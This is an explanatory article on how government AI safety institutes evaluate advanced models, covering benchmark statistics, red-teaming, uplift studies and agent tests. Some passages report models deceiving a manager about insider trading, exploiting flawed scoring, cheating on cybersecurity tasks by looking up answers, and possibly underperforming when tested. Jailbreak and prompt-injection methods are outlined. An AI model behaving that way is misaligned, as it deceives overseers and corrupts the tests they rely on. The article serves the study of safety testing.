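# How AI Safety Institutes Test Advanced AI: Automated Assessment, Red-Teaming, Human Uplift Studies, Agent Evaluation and Certification

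## What are AI safety institutes testing for, and with which methods?

An AI safety institute is a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, chiefly by testing the models that companies build. The United Kingdom launched the first one at the AI Safety Summit of November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. It is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has, by its own count, more than 100 technical staff. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. The two institutes and eight other members form the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which has begun to publish joint guidance for outside testers, starting with *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026).

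AI safety institutes mostly run evaluations. An evaluation is a set of tasks that testers give an AI model or system, under stated conditions, to measure what it can do or how it behaves. For example, testers might give a model a virology exam or tell it to break into a practice computer network.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) made the founding case for government testing of AI models, which companies also test themselves. Developers' own safety research followed no common standard of quality. Most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies that built them, and nobody outside could verify the results. A public body would be free of commercial pressure. To judge whether a model's advice would really help someone build a weapon, a tester may also need very sensitive knowledge that only governments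 hold. Tests that depend on such knowledge require a state institute, whereas a university or an auditing firm could provide independence.

UK AISI still depends on companies' consent to get models before release. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reported in October 2026 that the institute had this access under voluntary agreements and was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

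### Verification and validation

Engineers check a finished product in two ways. Verification establishes whether it meets its specification, the statement of how it should behave, and validation establishes whether it is fit for its intended use. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) phrases the first as "did I build the system right?" and the second as "did I build the right system?" For example, a hospital lift may meet its specification by carrying its rated weight and stopping level with each floor, but still fail validation because its doors are too narrow for a bed.

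Neither check carries over easily to a general-purpose model, one that can perform or adapt to a wide range of tasks. A developer can specify some behavior, such as a rule against helping anyone build a bomb, but not the right response to everything that anyone might type. Even those partial specifications are hard to verify. Song and colleagues mention a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions to people who asked in Morse code, a flaw discovered only after release. A specification can also be wrong. In another of their cases, a model exploited weaknesses in how its programming work was scored, so it met the specification as written without solving the problems.

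Validation requires an intended use, and a general-purpose model has no single one. The same model may sort job applications for one firm and moderate a forum for another. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) gives these uses different measures of success. For a hiring tool, the priority might be to avoid missing deserving candidates, while for a moderation tool it may matter more that the content it flags actually breaks the rules. An assessment of the model alone would have to hold for both uses, and for uses that nobody has thought of yet.

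The institutes measure particular properties that would matter a great deal if a model had them, which is a more limited task than verifying the model. The AI Safety Institute (2024) began with misuse (chemical, biological and cyber), effects on individuals and society, systems that act with little supervision, and safeguards, meaning the measures a developer uses to stop users from getting harmful information or actions from a model. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* uses the word "verification" in a looser sense, for checking what companies claim about their models. Checking one stated claim is a much smaller job than verifying a model, and testers can do it.

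### The four methods

UK AISI was three months old when, in February 2024, it set out four evaluation techniques and left room for others.

In automated capability assessments, testers ask different models the same safety-relevant questions and compare their answers. The institute called these assessments "broad but shallow". In its own early example, language models' accuracy on 101 microbiology questions rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. This is good evidence of a trend, but it doesn't show whether anyone could use the answers to do microbiology.

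In red-teaming, experts in a field probe a model's abilities and try to break its safeguards. Working with the company Faculty AI, the institute found that basic prompting immediately got past the safeguards and produced help with a dual-use task, one with both legitimate and harmful applications. More sophisticated attacks took a couple of hours, and people with fairly low skills could carry them out. Sometimes the safeguards never triggered, so no attack was needed.

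Human uplift evaluations measure how much a model would help someone carry out a harmful task, compared with existing tools such as internet search. The AI Security Institute's early work did not always include this comparison. Its study with the security firm Trail of Bits scored language models against experts on the separate steps of a cyberattack, but relied on expert judgement and had no group of people working without a model. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* later reported a result that does include the comparison. Non-experts who used AI to write a laboratory protocol for recovering viruses had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with a group that had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). This is an odds ratio, so it does not mean they were 4.7 times as likely to succeed, and it covers only the written protocol, not laboratory work.

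AI agent evaluations test systems that make longer-term plans, work semi-autonomously and use tools such as web browsers. METR, a research organisation that specialises in such tests, gave an agent only the instruction to steal the login details of a student who had volunteered. The agent drew up a plan, in one instance researched the student accurately, and drafted a convincing email. It failed to build a fake university website or finish setting up an account to send the email from.

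The four categories are still useful, but they overlap because they sort tests by different things: who questions the model, whether the testers measure a model or a person, and what tools the model has. In *Early lessons*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats agent evaluations as a subset of automated ones. Red-teaming in the 2024 sense covers both abilities and safeguards, whereas the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science uses "red-team testing" for attacks on a system's weak points and lists expert assessment of abilities separately. By December 2025, after research on more than 30 systems, AISI had expanded its list to six methods. It added long written tasks, such as writing a full laboratory protocol, and studies of how AI affects its users, such as whether they become emotionally dependent on it.

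### How the methods fit together

The institute meant the methods to be used together. Automated tests can check many abilities cheaply, and experts use the results to decide what to examine more closely. UK AISI later turned this into a schedule, which it described as a work in progress. Automated tests come first and take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. If they suggest that a worrying ability has grown since earlier models, testers spend one to two weeks on tailored attempts to draw it out, new attacks on the safeguards and some expert red-teaming. Full red-teaming, perhaps with an uplift study, follows a large increase in ability or an alarming finding and can take several weeks.

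Screening is the weak point, because if a screening test misses an ability, the institute doesn't run the deeper tests that might have found it. The institute lists such false negatives among its open questions, and there is reason to expect some. Quick automated tests of cyber skills often fail to show the most a model can do, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, so the institute also has mixed teams of cyber and AI specialists work on the same models. Red-teaming goes deeper but covers fewer areas, and testers usually run each scenario only once.

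Uplift studies show how people actually use a model and how much it improves their performance. Researchers can use these results to decide what score on an automated test should cause concern. Uplift studies are too slow to run in every field, but once researchers have that reference point, they can track later models with automated tests.

Agent evaluations test what a model can do without human help. A model can be useful to a person without being able to act alone. METR's phishing agent, for example, could do the research and the writing but got stuck setting up an email account, which a human accomplice would probably have done in minutes.

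### Ability, tendency and safeguard strength

A test can measure a model's capabilities, its propensities, or the strength of its safeguards, and much confusion comes from mistaking a result about one for a result about another. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) defines a capability as what a model can do when testers push it to its limits, and a propensity as what it tends to do by default. Safeguard strength is how hard it is for a user to get past the developer's protections.

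Apollo Research, another specialist testing group, tested a language model's tendency to deceive. The researchers set up the model as a trading agent for a fictional company, made it aware that insider trading is illegal, sent it messages about a risk of bankruptcy and then gave it an insider tip. The agent bought the stock 70% of the time, and when its manager asked about the tip, it frequently denied having had one. Any language model can write a false sentence, but the experiment measured how often this one did so in this situation. The AI Safety Institute warned that a single demonstration supports no conclusion about how likely such behaviour is in real deployment.

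Whether a test measures ability, safeguards or tendency affects how testers should run it and interpret the results. Suppose a model refuses to explain how to disable an alarm. The refusal is a problem for someone measuring ability, because it hides whether the model knows how. Someone measuring safeguards would count it as the protection working and then try to break that protection, while someone measuring tendency would just record the refusal.

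Tendency and safeguard strength can be hard to distinguish. UK AISI wrote a set of requests for technical help with crime, including one about embezzling from an employer without alerting the auditors, and reworded them to make a large collection. A language model then graded each reply as substantial help, insubstantial help or a refusal. The institute interprets a high share of substantial replies as both a tendency to comply and a weakness in the training that should produce refusals. Both interpretations seem right for this kind of safeguard, because training a model to refuse changes its tendencies. A separate filter that blocks replies after the model has written them would be a safeguard that doesn't affect the model's tendencies.

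### Models, systems and the parts of a test

That filter is part of the system, not the model. A model is the trained program that turns inputs into outputs, and a system is the product built around it, including its filters, information sources and tools. Singapore AISI illustrates the difference with hallucination, where a language model makes things up. A model on its own may invent a historical fact, a customer-service chatbot may invent a refund policy, and a system with permission to act may issue the wrong refund. A good score for the model therefore does not show that the chatbot is fit to deploy. But the chatbot has a known job, so testers can try to validate it for that job, which is harder to do for a general-purpose model.

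Five terms recur in any account of how these tests run:

- Elicitation is the work of adjusting prompts, tools and settings so that a test shows the level of ability that it sets out to measure.
- A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act.
- A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that should keep a tested agent's actions from reaching anything outside.
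- An LLM judge is a language model that grades another model's answers or actions, usually against criteria from human experts.
- A transcript is the full record of a test run, including the prompts, the model's reasoning, its use of tools and its outputs.

The AI Security Institute found that on SWE-bench, a public set of software-engineering tasks, the best scaffolds of late 2024 raised the average success rate by almost 40% over the best model with a minimal scaffold. A model's score depends on the scaffold and the amount of elicitation as well as on the model itself.

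### What the institutes decline to say

UK AISI has limited its claims from the start. In 2024, the AI Safety Institute wrote that its evaluations are not comprehensive assessments of a system's safety and that "the goal is not to designate any system as 'safe.'" It is not a regulator. It gives developers feedback without any warranty of accuracy, and the company decides whether to release a model. Ilott and Leung, then the institute's director and chief technology officer, added in *Our First Year* that the tests are not "government safety certificates". The scientific reason, according to *Early lessons*, is that the field is too young to support certification. The position had not changed by August 2026, when Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours of Advanced AI* reported that the institute neither approves nor bans models.

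Some of this is ordinary legal caution, but it also reflects a limit of testing. A model that fails a dangerous task may lack the ability or may only have needed a better prompt, so Grey and Segerie hold that evaluations can confirm a capability but cannot prove its absence. Song and colleagues likewise judge current tests insufficient to rule out a given harmful ability or behaviour. Calling a model safe would require ruling out many such abilities and behaviours across every use.

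A warning requires less evidence than that, since one convincing success is enough to justify it. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes findings being used in this way. They inform policy and are shared with AI companies and national security partners, and developers use them to strengthen their safeguards.

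## How does an automated capability assessment work?

In an automated capability assessment, testers give a model a fixed set of questions or tasks, and software grades the answers. The tasks and their scoring rule together form a benchmark. Grading may take minutes, but most of the work goes into deciding how to set up the assessment. A careless decision can change a model's score by more than the difference between two rival models' scores.

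Two official documents, both voluntary, set out the procedure. In January 2026 CAISI released a draft of NIST AI 800-2 and took comments until the end of March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's three parts: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. In July the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) completed its own guidance for outside testers who run existing benchmarks. The Network's guidance builds on the NIST document, which it still cites as a draft. It adds detail on elicitation but leaves out the interpretation of results.

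### What to measure, and with which questions

Testers should write down why they are testing before they run anything, because most later choices depend on the purpose. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises practical advice from the French institute INESIA that testers should be clear about what decision the work will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step. Running a test has little point if no possible score would change anything.

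Assessors next define the construct, which is the ability the test should measure. It must be precise enough to score, such as "finding the faulty line in a short program" rather than "cyber skill". A precise construct also shows what the score will leave out, such as the ability to exploit the fault once it is found. A construct may have parts that need to be measured separately. For example, if each program comes with a page of formatting rules for the answer, some models will fail because they misread the rules, and the score will mix fault-finding with instruction-following.

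Once testers have defined the construct, they survey existing benchmarks and, where possible, read the questions themselves. They check how each benchmark was built and whether its difficulty suits the models under test. They also look for a baseline to compare scores against. On multiple-choice questions with four options, blind guessing earns 25%, so a score of 30% means very little. On open questions, 30% would be impressive if human experts managed only 20%.

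If no existing benchmark fits, evaluators need a new one. DualChem, a chemistry benchmark released in October 2026, came from a partnership between the company Scale AI and CAISI, which had just been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Experts curated its 600 questions and PhD-level evaluators reviewed them, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

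Errors in the answer key need particular care because they can make an agent look overconfident when it is right. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes this problem in τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. Some agents solved tasks and were confident they had done so, but the faulty key marked them wrong. When the researchers removed the tasks with known errors, almost every agent was better at predicting its own failures than it had seemed.

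### Fixing the protocol

The protocol is the full set of instructions for running the test. It covers which items to use, how to word the prompts, how to query the model and how to score its answers. Evaluators should grade every model the same way, but whether they should use the same prompts depends on the purpose of the test. If a prompt suits model A but confuses model B, giving it to both is a fair way to compare how they handle that prompt, but a poor way to compare what they can do.

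The protocol should specify several settings that affect the score. One is reasoning effort, the amount of intermediate working a model does before it answers. More effort generally raises the cost and improves results, and the improvement can be large in fields such as advanced mathematics. If model A runs at high effort and model B at low effort, the difference in their scores partly reflects the difference in effort, so testers should report the setting next to the score. They should also report whether the developer's safeguards were on.

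Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. Setting it to zero does not make the answers fully repeatable. For example, providers process many users' requests in batches, and the batching can change the output.

The same model can also perform differently depending on which company provides it. One provider may store the model's numbers at lower precision to save memory (quantisation), accept only shorter inputs or format the prompts incorrectly. The Network's remedy is to run a handful of exploratory items first and compare the results with scores that the developer or others have published. This will reveal a badly broken model but not a drop of a few points in its score, because after three right answers out of five, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. To detect smaller differences, testers have to run a larger sample through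 each provider.

The Network also considers preregistration best practice. The team writes, reviews and approves its experiment plan and a draft of its report before it starts work on the model. This prevents anyone from choosing an analysis because it gives the most striking result.

### Elicitation, and why some questions stay out of sight

For elicitation, AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the usual techniques:

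- prompts that encourage the model to plan or to break the task into steps
- tools such as a command line or internet access
- several candidate answers, from which the tester or the software picks the best
- a scaffold in which the model can revise its work
- several copies of the model that criticise one another

The institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance about as much as training the model with five to twenty times as much computation would.

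How hard testers should try to get the best performance from a model depends on whose use the test is meant to represent. An amateur will type a plain request, while a well-funded group can build a scaffold and pay for thousands of attempts. Testers can imitate either, as long as they report which one they chose. To measure how a model performs in ordinary use, they should use only the settings an ordinary user would have.

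Elicitation is trial and error, so testers can easily make the mistake of adjusting the prompt on the same questions that produce the reported score. Suppose a tester tries 20 prompts on 50 questions, and the model has a 62% chance of getting each question right whatever the prompt. The 20 scores will still vary by chance, and the best of them will average about 75%. A tester who reports the best score will therefore overstate the model's ability by about 13 percentage points on average, and the apparent gain will disappear on new questions. With real questions the inflation is usually smaller, because some are easy or hard under any prompt, but it grows with the number of prompts.

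The Network's solution is to divide the questions into three sets with no overlap. Testers use an exploratory set of 2 to 5 items to experiment by hand and look closely at the model's behaviour. They compare prompts, tools and settings on a tuning set, typically 70 to 80% of the items. The other 20 to 30% form the evaluation set, which nobody looks at until tuning is over. Only this set counts towards the reported score.

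The split would leave only 40 to 60 questions of a 200-question benchmark for the final score, and a score of 68% on 50 questions is uncertain by about 13 percentage points in either direction. The Network offers the percentages only as a rule of thumb, because tuning depends on the absolute number of items available. A larger share of a very large benchmark can therefore go to the evaluation set.

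Testers should also record every setting they tried, including the ones they dropped, so that others can judge whether the final test was fair. UK AISI has its researchers report failed attempts as well as successful ones, partly so that colleagues don't repeat the failures.

### Running the test and scoring the answers

Testers begin with small runs and fix whatever breaks before paying for the full one. Ready-made software such as Inspect and Moonshot handles queries and errors, keeps logs, and makes the test easier for another team to repeat.

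Each question should get several attempts, or trials, because a model may answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Testers then have to combine the trials into a score. One common choice is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Testers don't know p. They run n attempts, where n is at least k, count the c successes and estimate

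pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a, so the fraction is the share of groups of k attempts that contain no success. With 3 successes in 10 attempts, pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%.

The choice of scoring formula can matter more than the choice of model. If a model gets a question right 70% of the time, its average score on that question is 70%, but its pass@5, the chance that at least one of five attempts is right, is 99.8%. The score is 84% if testers require a majority of the five attempts to be right, and 17% if they require all five. The 99.8% is the relevant figure for an attacker who can try five times and tell when an attempt has worked, while the 17% is more relevant to a business that needs the right answer every time.

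A benchmark average also doesn't show whether a model fails the same questions every time. If one model always solves half of the questions and never solves the rest, and another has an even chance on every question, both average 50%. But their pass@5, the chance of solving a question at least once in five attempts, is 50% for the first and 97% for the second. Researchers at Princeton University argue that this difference matters to anyone who deploys a system, because they can plan around failures on known tasks but not around failures that change from run to run. The researchers ran every task five times and object that NIST's draft treats the number of trials mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.

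The objection seems right for systems that people will rely on, but cost still limits how many trials evaluators can run. A statistical model can get more information from a few trials. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) models the spread of success rates across tasks with a mixture of beta distributions, which are flexible curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Its estimates from 5 trials per task closely matched a reference based on 80.

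Software can grade a multiple-choice answer by comparing letters. For free text, testers often use an LLM judge with a rubric, which lists what an answer must contain to earn each grade. Testers need to check the judge by having people grade a representative sample of the answers and comparing the two sets of grades. This check matters because LLM judges and human graders disagreed on some answers in the Network's joint tests.

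The rate at which a judge agrees with human graders can overstate how well it grades. If people pass 90% of the answers, a judge that passes everything will agree with them 90% of the time. Statistics such as Cohen's kappa correct for the agreement expected by chance, and would give this judge a score of zero. The direction of the errors also matters, because a judge that scores long answers too highly will favour whichever model writes more.

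Human grades can also correct the score. Suppose a judge passes 700 of 1,000 answers. People grade a random 100 of the 1,000 and pass 64, while the judge passed 72 of the same 100. The judge's pass rate was 8 percentage points too high on this sample, so the estimate for the whole set is corrected from 70% to 62%. This is the basic idea of prediction-powered inference, a technique the Network suggests. The estimate uses all 1,000 of the judge's cheap grades, but it is still uncertain because people graded only 100 answers.

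### Is model A really better than model B?

Suppose two models answer the same 200 questions. Model A gets 136 right (68%) and model B gets 124 right (62%). How confident can the testers be that A is better?

The usual way to answer is with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated samples. If the testers treat the two scores as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

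√(0.68 × 0.32/200 + 0.62 × 0.38/200) ≈ 0.048

An interval of 1.96 standard errors on each side runs from about −3 to 15 points. It includes zero, so on this calculation B might be as good as A or better.

But the scores are not independent, since both models answered the same questions. Suppose that A alone was right on 20 of them and B alone on 8. Both were right on 116 and both wrong on 56, and these 172 questions have no bearing on which model is ahead. The paired calculation uses the disagreements:

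√(20 + 8 − (20 − 8)²/200) / 200 ≈ 0.026

The interval now runs from about 1 to 11 points and excludes zero. The testers didn't need to add questions, only to keep the result for each question instead of the two totals. This is one reason a published percentage is a poor substitute for the underlying data.

Testers can use the same reasoning before a test to work out how many questions they need. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 6 points at the usual 5% threshold, they need about 1,000 questions per model if each model answers a separate sample. If both models answer the same questions and disagree as often as A and B do here, about 300 are enough.

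Comparing many models can also produce false alarms. Among 22 models there are 231 possible pairs, and even if all 22 were equally good, about 12 pairs would appear to differ at the 5% threshold. One statistical correction, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of false alarms among the differences that a study reports. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) applied it to its main tests and labelled the remaining analyses as exploratory.

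### Accuracy on these questions, or on questions like them?

Testers rarely state the assumption behind the interval for A and B, which is that the 200 questions are a sample from some larger class. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-3) makes this assumption explicit. It distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all similar questions.

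The two have different margins of error. Chance enters a score through the model, which may answer the same question differently on another attempt, and through the selection of questions. Only the model's own inconsistency matters for benchmark accuracy, because the questions are fixed. Generalized accuracy is subject to both. With n questions and K attempts at each, the variance of the score is roughly

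B/n + W/(nK)

where B is the variance in success rates between questions and W is the average variance between attempts at the same question. For benchmark accuracy, the B/n term drops out.

Model A scored 68% on 200 questions. If three-quarters of the variance lies between questions, one attempt at each question gives a margin of error of about 3 percentage points either way for benchmark accuracy and 6.5 for generalized accuracy. Ten attempts at each question reduce the benchmark margin to about 1 point but the generalized margin only to 5.7, so narrowing the latter much further requires more questions.

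Keller and colleagues recommend estimating generalized accuracy with a generalized linear mixed model, a kind of regression that is common in other fields but rare in AI testing. In its simplest form, it gives each AI model m an ability θ and each question i a difficulty d, and assumes that

log(p / (1 − p)) = θₘ − dᵢ

where p is the probability that the model answers the question correctly. A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance on a question of difficulty 0, and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 2. The regression treats the difficulties as random draws from a common distribution and estimates everything together. The answers of all the models therefore help to establish how hard each question is.

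The team tried this on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (multilingual knowledge questions). NIST's *New Report* compares the methods on GPQA-Diamond, where they produced similar accuracy figures but different intervals. The simple calculation that most testers use gave intervals that were far too wide for benchmark accuracy. Its intervals for generalized accuracy were valid but wider than the mixed model's. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so a claim that one model beats another can depend on which kind of accuracy the tester means.

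The difficulty estimates showed that chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were especially hard for the 22 models. The question writers' difficulty labels, which ranged from undergraduate to expert level, bore little relation to how hard the questions were for the models. Either different questions are hard for people and for models, or the labels were inaccurate.

The contrast between the two imaginary 50% models also appears in real data. In BIG-Bench Hard, one set of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether logical arguments are valid. On the table problems, the models tended to give consistent results on any one question, but some questions were much harder than others. On the logic problems, they were less consistent on each question, and the questions varied less in difficulty.

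The mixed model's precision depends on extra assumptions. The simple form above, for instance, assumes that a question that is hard for one AI model is hard for all of them. Testers can check some of these assumptions against the data. Every estimate of generalized accuracy also rests on an assumption that is harder to check, that the questions were drawn at random from a defined pool. Benchmark writers seldom choose questions this way, so it may be unclear which "similar questions" the result covers.

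### Reading the logs

A score does not show why a model failed. The Network therefore asks testers to keep the full record of each run, including the LLM judge's grading, along with the model version, provider, settings and exact code version. Testers then read transcripts, starting with failures and odd results. A model may have given the right answer in the wrong format, misunderstood the instructions or refused without making that explicit. These problems look the same in the total score but need different fixes.

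Evaluators also need to read the transcripts of successful attempts. When NIST examined transcripts from Cybench, a set of 40 cybersecurity challenges, it found three instances in which OpenAI's GPT-5 had solved a challenge by looking up a solution online, and one in which OpenAI's o3 had. Evaluators may also find a model cheating in other ways, or remarking that it seems to be in a test.

Nobody can read a hundred thousand transcripts, so testers search them for common refusal phrases or have another language model scan them for particular behaviour. Testers need to check these scanners against human labels, just as they do with LLM judges.

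### Saturation, contamination and blind tests

A benchmark becomes saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. Two models that score 97% and 98% on 200 questions differ by two answers, and a couple of errors in the answer key could account for that difference. In the mixed model, the questions are too easy for the models' ability, so nearly every answer is right and adds almost no information. Testers can only replace the questions with harder ones.

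Contamination is harder to detect. If a benchmark's questions are public, they can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then do better on them than on new questions of the same kind. Training on the format alone can have the same effect. The statistics above don't reveal this, because a model that has memorised the answers will give them consistently, which produces a narrow interval around an inflated score.

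The main defence is to keep questions or answers private. Scale AI withheld DualChem's data for this reason. Max Fenkell, who runs the company's government relations, told FedScoop that models overfit to widely distributed tests. The best of the roughly 30 models that Scale tested scored about 67%, which leaves room for higher scores. However, outsiders cannot check questions they cannot see. As a compromise, NIST suggests that testers publish the transcripts for a representative part of the benchmark and withhold the rest. Private questions can also leak during testing, because a tester who queries a model on its developer's servers sends the questions to those servers.

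In July 2026 NIST launched a voluntary programme for blind testing, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE). According to NIST's *AITE Overview*, some participants contribute a task and an original dataset that other participants cannot access, while others submit models. NIST tests the models on the hidden data in a closed environment and publishes the scores with the names of the organisations that submitted the models.

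The three tasks so far all involve images. Models interpret measurements of quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures that can hold single electrons), check whether a list of variants in a stretch of human genome is correct, and decide whether video frames show a public safety emergency. The test sets contain 641, 10,000 and 3,000 trials, respectively.

NIST's *AITE Test Results* began with one example model, which had an average error rate of 0.56 on the genome task, with an interval of 0.55 to 0.57. This measure weights false alarms and misses equally, so the model did worse than flipping a coin, which would score about 0.50.

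AITE is some way from being useful to safety institutes. It has three tasks so far, none of which concerns a dangerous ability, though NIST hopes eventually to have hundreds. NIST also warns in its *FAQs* against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks. The institutes could borrow the arrangement, in which a neutral body holds the questions and applies the same scoring to everyone.

### What a benchmark score leaves open

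Hidden questions and careful statistics make a score a more accurate measure of performance on a certain kind of question, but they cannot show that it was the right kind. Automation makes this problem worse because it favours abilities that software can grade. It is easy to mark whether a model can name the faulty line in a program, but hard to mark whether it could help an intruder through weeks of work on a company's network, so a tester may drift towards the easier question without noticing. Generalized accuracy does not solve this problem either, since it extends only to more questions of the same type. Linking test performance to real use therefore requires separate evidence.

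A good average score is also little help in understanding how a system fails. The Princeton University researchers evaluated 14 leading models in more than 500 benchmark runs. They found that accuracy had risen steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, but reliability had improved only slightly. They define reliability as consistency, robustness to small changes and the ability to predict failure. An ordinary accuracy score also counts a reply in the wrong format and the deletion of a company's database as one failure each. The researchers argue that an agent with 90% accuracy may be a good assistant to someone who checks its work and still be unfit to work alone.

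## How is red-teaming done, and what does a failed attack show?

Red-teamers choose each question after reading the model's previous answer, so they can press on a vague reply or change their approach after a refusal. Testers can't do this with a benchmark, because its questions are fixed before the test begins.

They use this freedom for two different jobs. In expert probing, a specialist such as a virologist explores what information a model can provide, or what it can do, in their field. In safeguard testing, someone plays an attacker and tries to make the model do what its developer has forbidden. If the virologist gets nothing useful, the model may lack the information. A failed attack shows only that this attacker could not extract the information, which the model may still have.

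### Expert probing

At UK AISI, as Ilott and Leung describe it, experts on a particular threat question the model in depth about a scenario. The scenario has to specify the imagined user, because an answer that is useless to a trained chemist can greatly help a beginner. The expert works through the stages of the scenario, follows up on gaps, and judges whether the answers are correct and tell the user anything they couldn't have found elsewhere. This works best on a version of the model without safeguards. The findings may give the developer a reason to strengthen its safeguards, but the model's ability to help is not itself a fault to fix. The institute can repeat the exercise on the next model to see whether that ability has grown.

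An expert can catch a mistake that no answer key anticipated, such as a laboratory step that sounds right but would ruin the experiment. But the result depends heavily on who asks the questions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviews the outside tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra for biological threats in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). Two leading experts found the model weak overall at coming up with threats. One testing group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements, and another, SecureBio, found some improvements and some regressions. Mowshowitz suspects that the model detected it was being tested and held back. The testers may also have measured different skills. Outsiders often can't settle such disagreements, because much of the evidence is too sensitive to publish.

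### Testing safeguards, step by step

Testers begin a safeguard test by deciding which attacker to imitate and what that attacker knows. Some tests cover agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants malicious instructions in an email, file or web page that an agent will read while working for someone else. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which contestants could see the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which harmful action they had to trigger. A real attacker would have to guess most of this, so the researchers treat the contestants' success rates as an upper bound. But the bound covers only attacks that use a single planted message, and an attacker who can send a second message after seeing what the first one did might do better.

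Testers also decide which layers of protection to attack. A product may combine a model trained to refuse, separate filters that screen its inputs and outputs, and a system for banning suspicious users. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of jailbreaks, which are attacks that get a model to give answers its developer's policy forbids. OpenAI ran these tests without the production filters, to measure the model's own resistance. A jailbreak that works on the model alone does not prove that the full product would fail. If an attack on the full product fails, the testers may not know which layer stopped it.

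Next, the testers need to define success. The AI Security Institute looks for universal jailbreaks, single methods that work across a range of malicious requests. It also requires the answers to be nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards, because a model can comply with a request and still give a poor answer. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) describes a test by the nonprofit FAR.AI in which an attack is universal if it succeeds on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology.

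Testers then have to grade thousands of attempts. In most of the hijacking scenarios, Dziemian and colleagues used two judges. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on criteria that always included whether the reply hid the attack from the user. An attack counted as successful only if it passed both. In an earlier competition, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, an automated system ruled first and contestants could appeal to human experts from UK AISI.

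Testers report working attacks to the developer privately. Dziemian and colleagues gave each company the attacks on its own models and gave UK AISI and CAISI the full set. The developer then tries to fix the weakness, and the testers attack again. A retest needs to include new attacks as well as the old ones, because a fix may block one wording of an attack and leave the underlying weakness in place. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier testing and also tested the model with its latest automated attackers.

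This cycle may take longer than a launch date allows. In May 2025, UK AISI began continuous testing of OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, not tied to any one launch, while CAISI worked with the company on the security of its agents. Even so, testers can't always check the final fix. When UK AISI tested GPT-5.5 in 2026, it took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI made several updates, but according to The Decoder, a configuration problem prevented the institute from verifying how well the final version worked.

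A model could pass any of these tests by refusing everything, so testers also need to run harmless requests. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines a test of whether refusals hold under common attacks with measures of how well models answer harmless questions.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

The most common measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed. It depends on what counts as an attempt. In the hijacking competition, contestants made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 of them for judging and succeeded 8,648 times. The researchers counted all attempts, which gives a success rate of 3.2%, but counting only submitted attempts gives 12.8%.

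An attacker can be likely to succeed after many attempts even if each one rarely works. The pass@k formula for benchmarks applies here too, with attacks in place of answers. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is about 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). After 300 attempts, it is about 95%.

The same calculation limits what testers can conclude when every attack fails. If the true success rate were 1%, 300 attempts would all fail only about 5% of the time, so testers who see 300 straight failures can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. In general, n straight failures give an upper limit of roughly 3/n. The true rate could well be 0.1%, in which case 300 attempts would all fail about three times in four. An attacker who made 3,000 attempts at that rate would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

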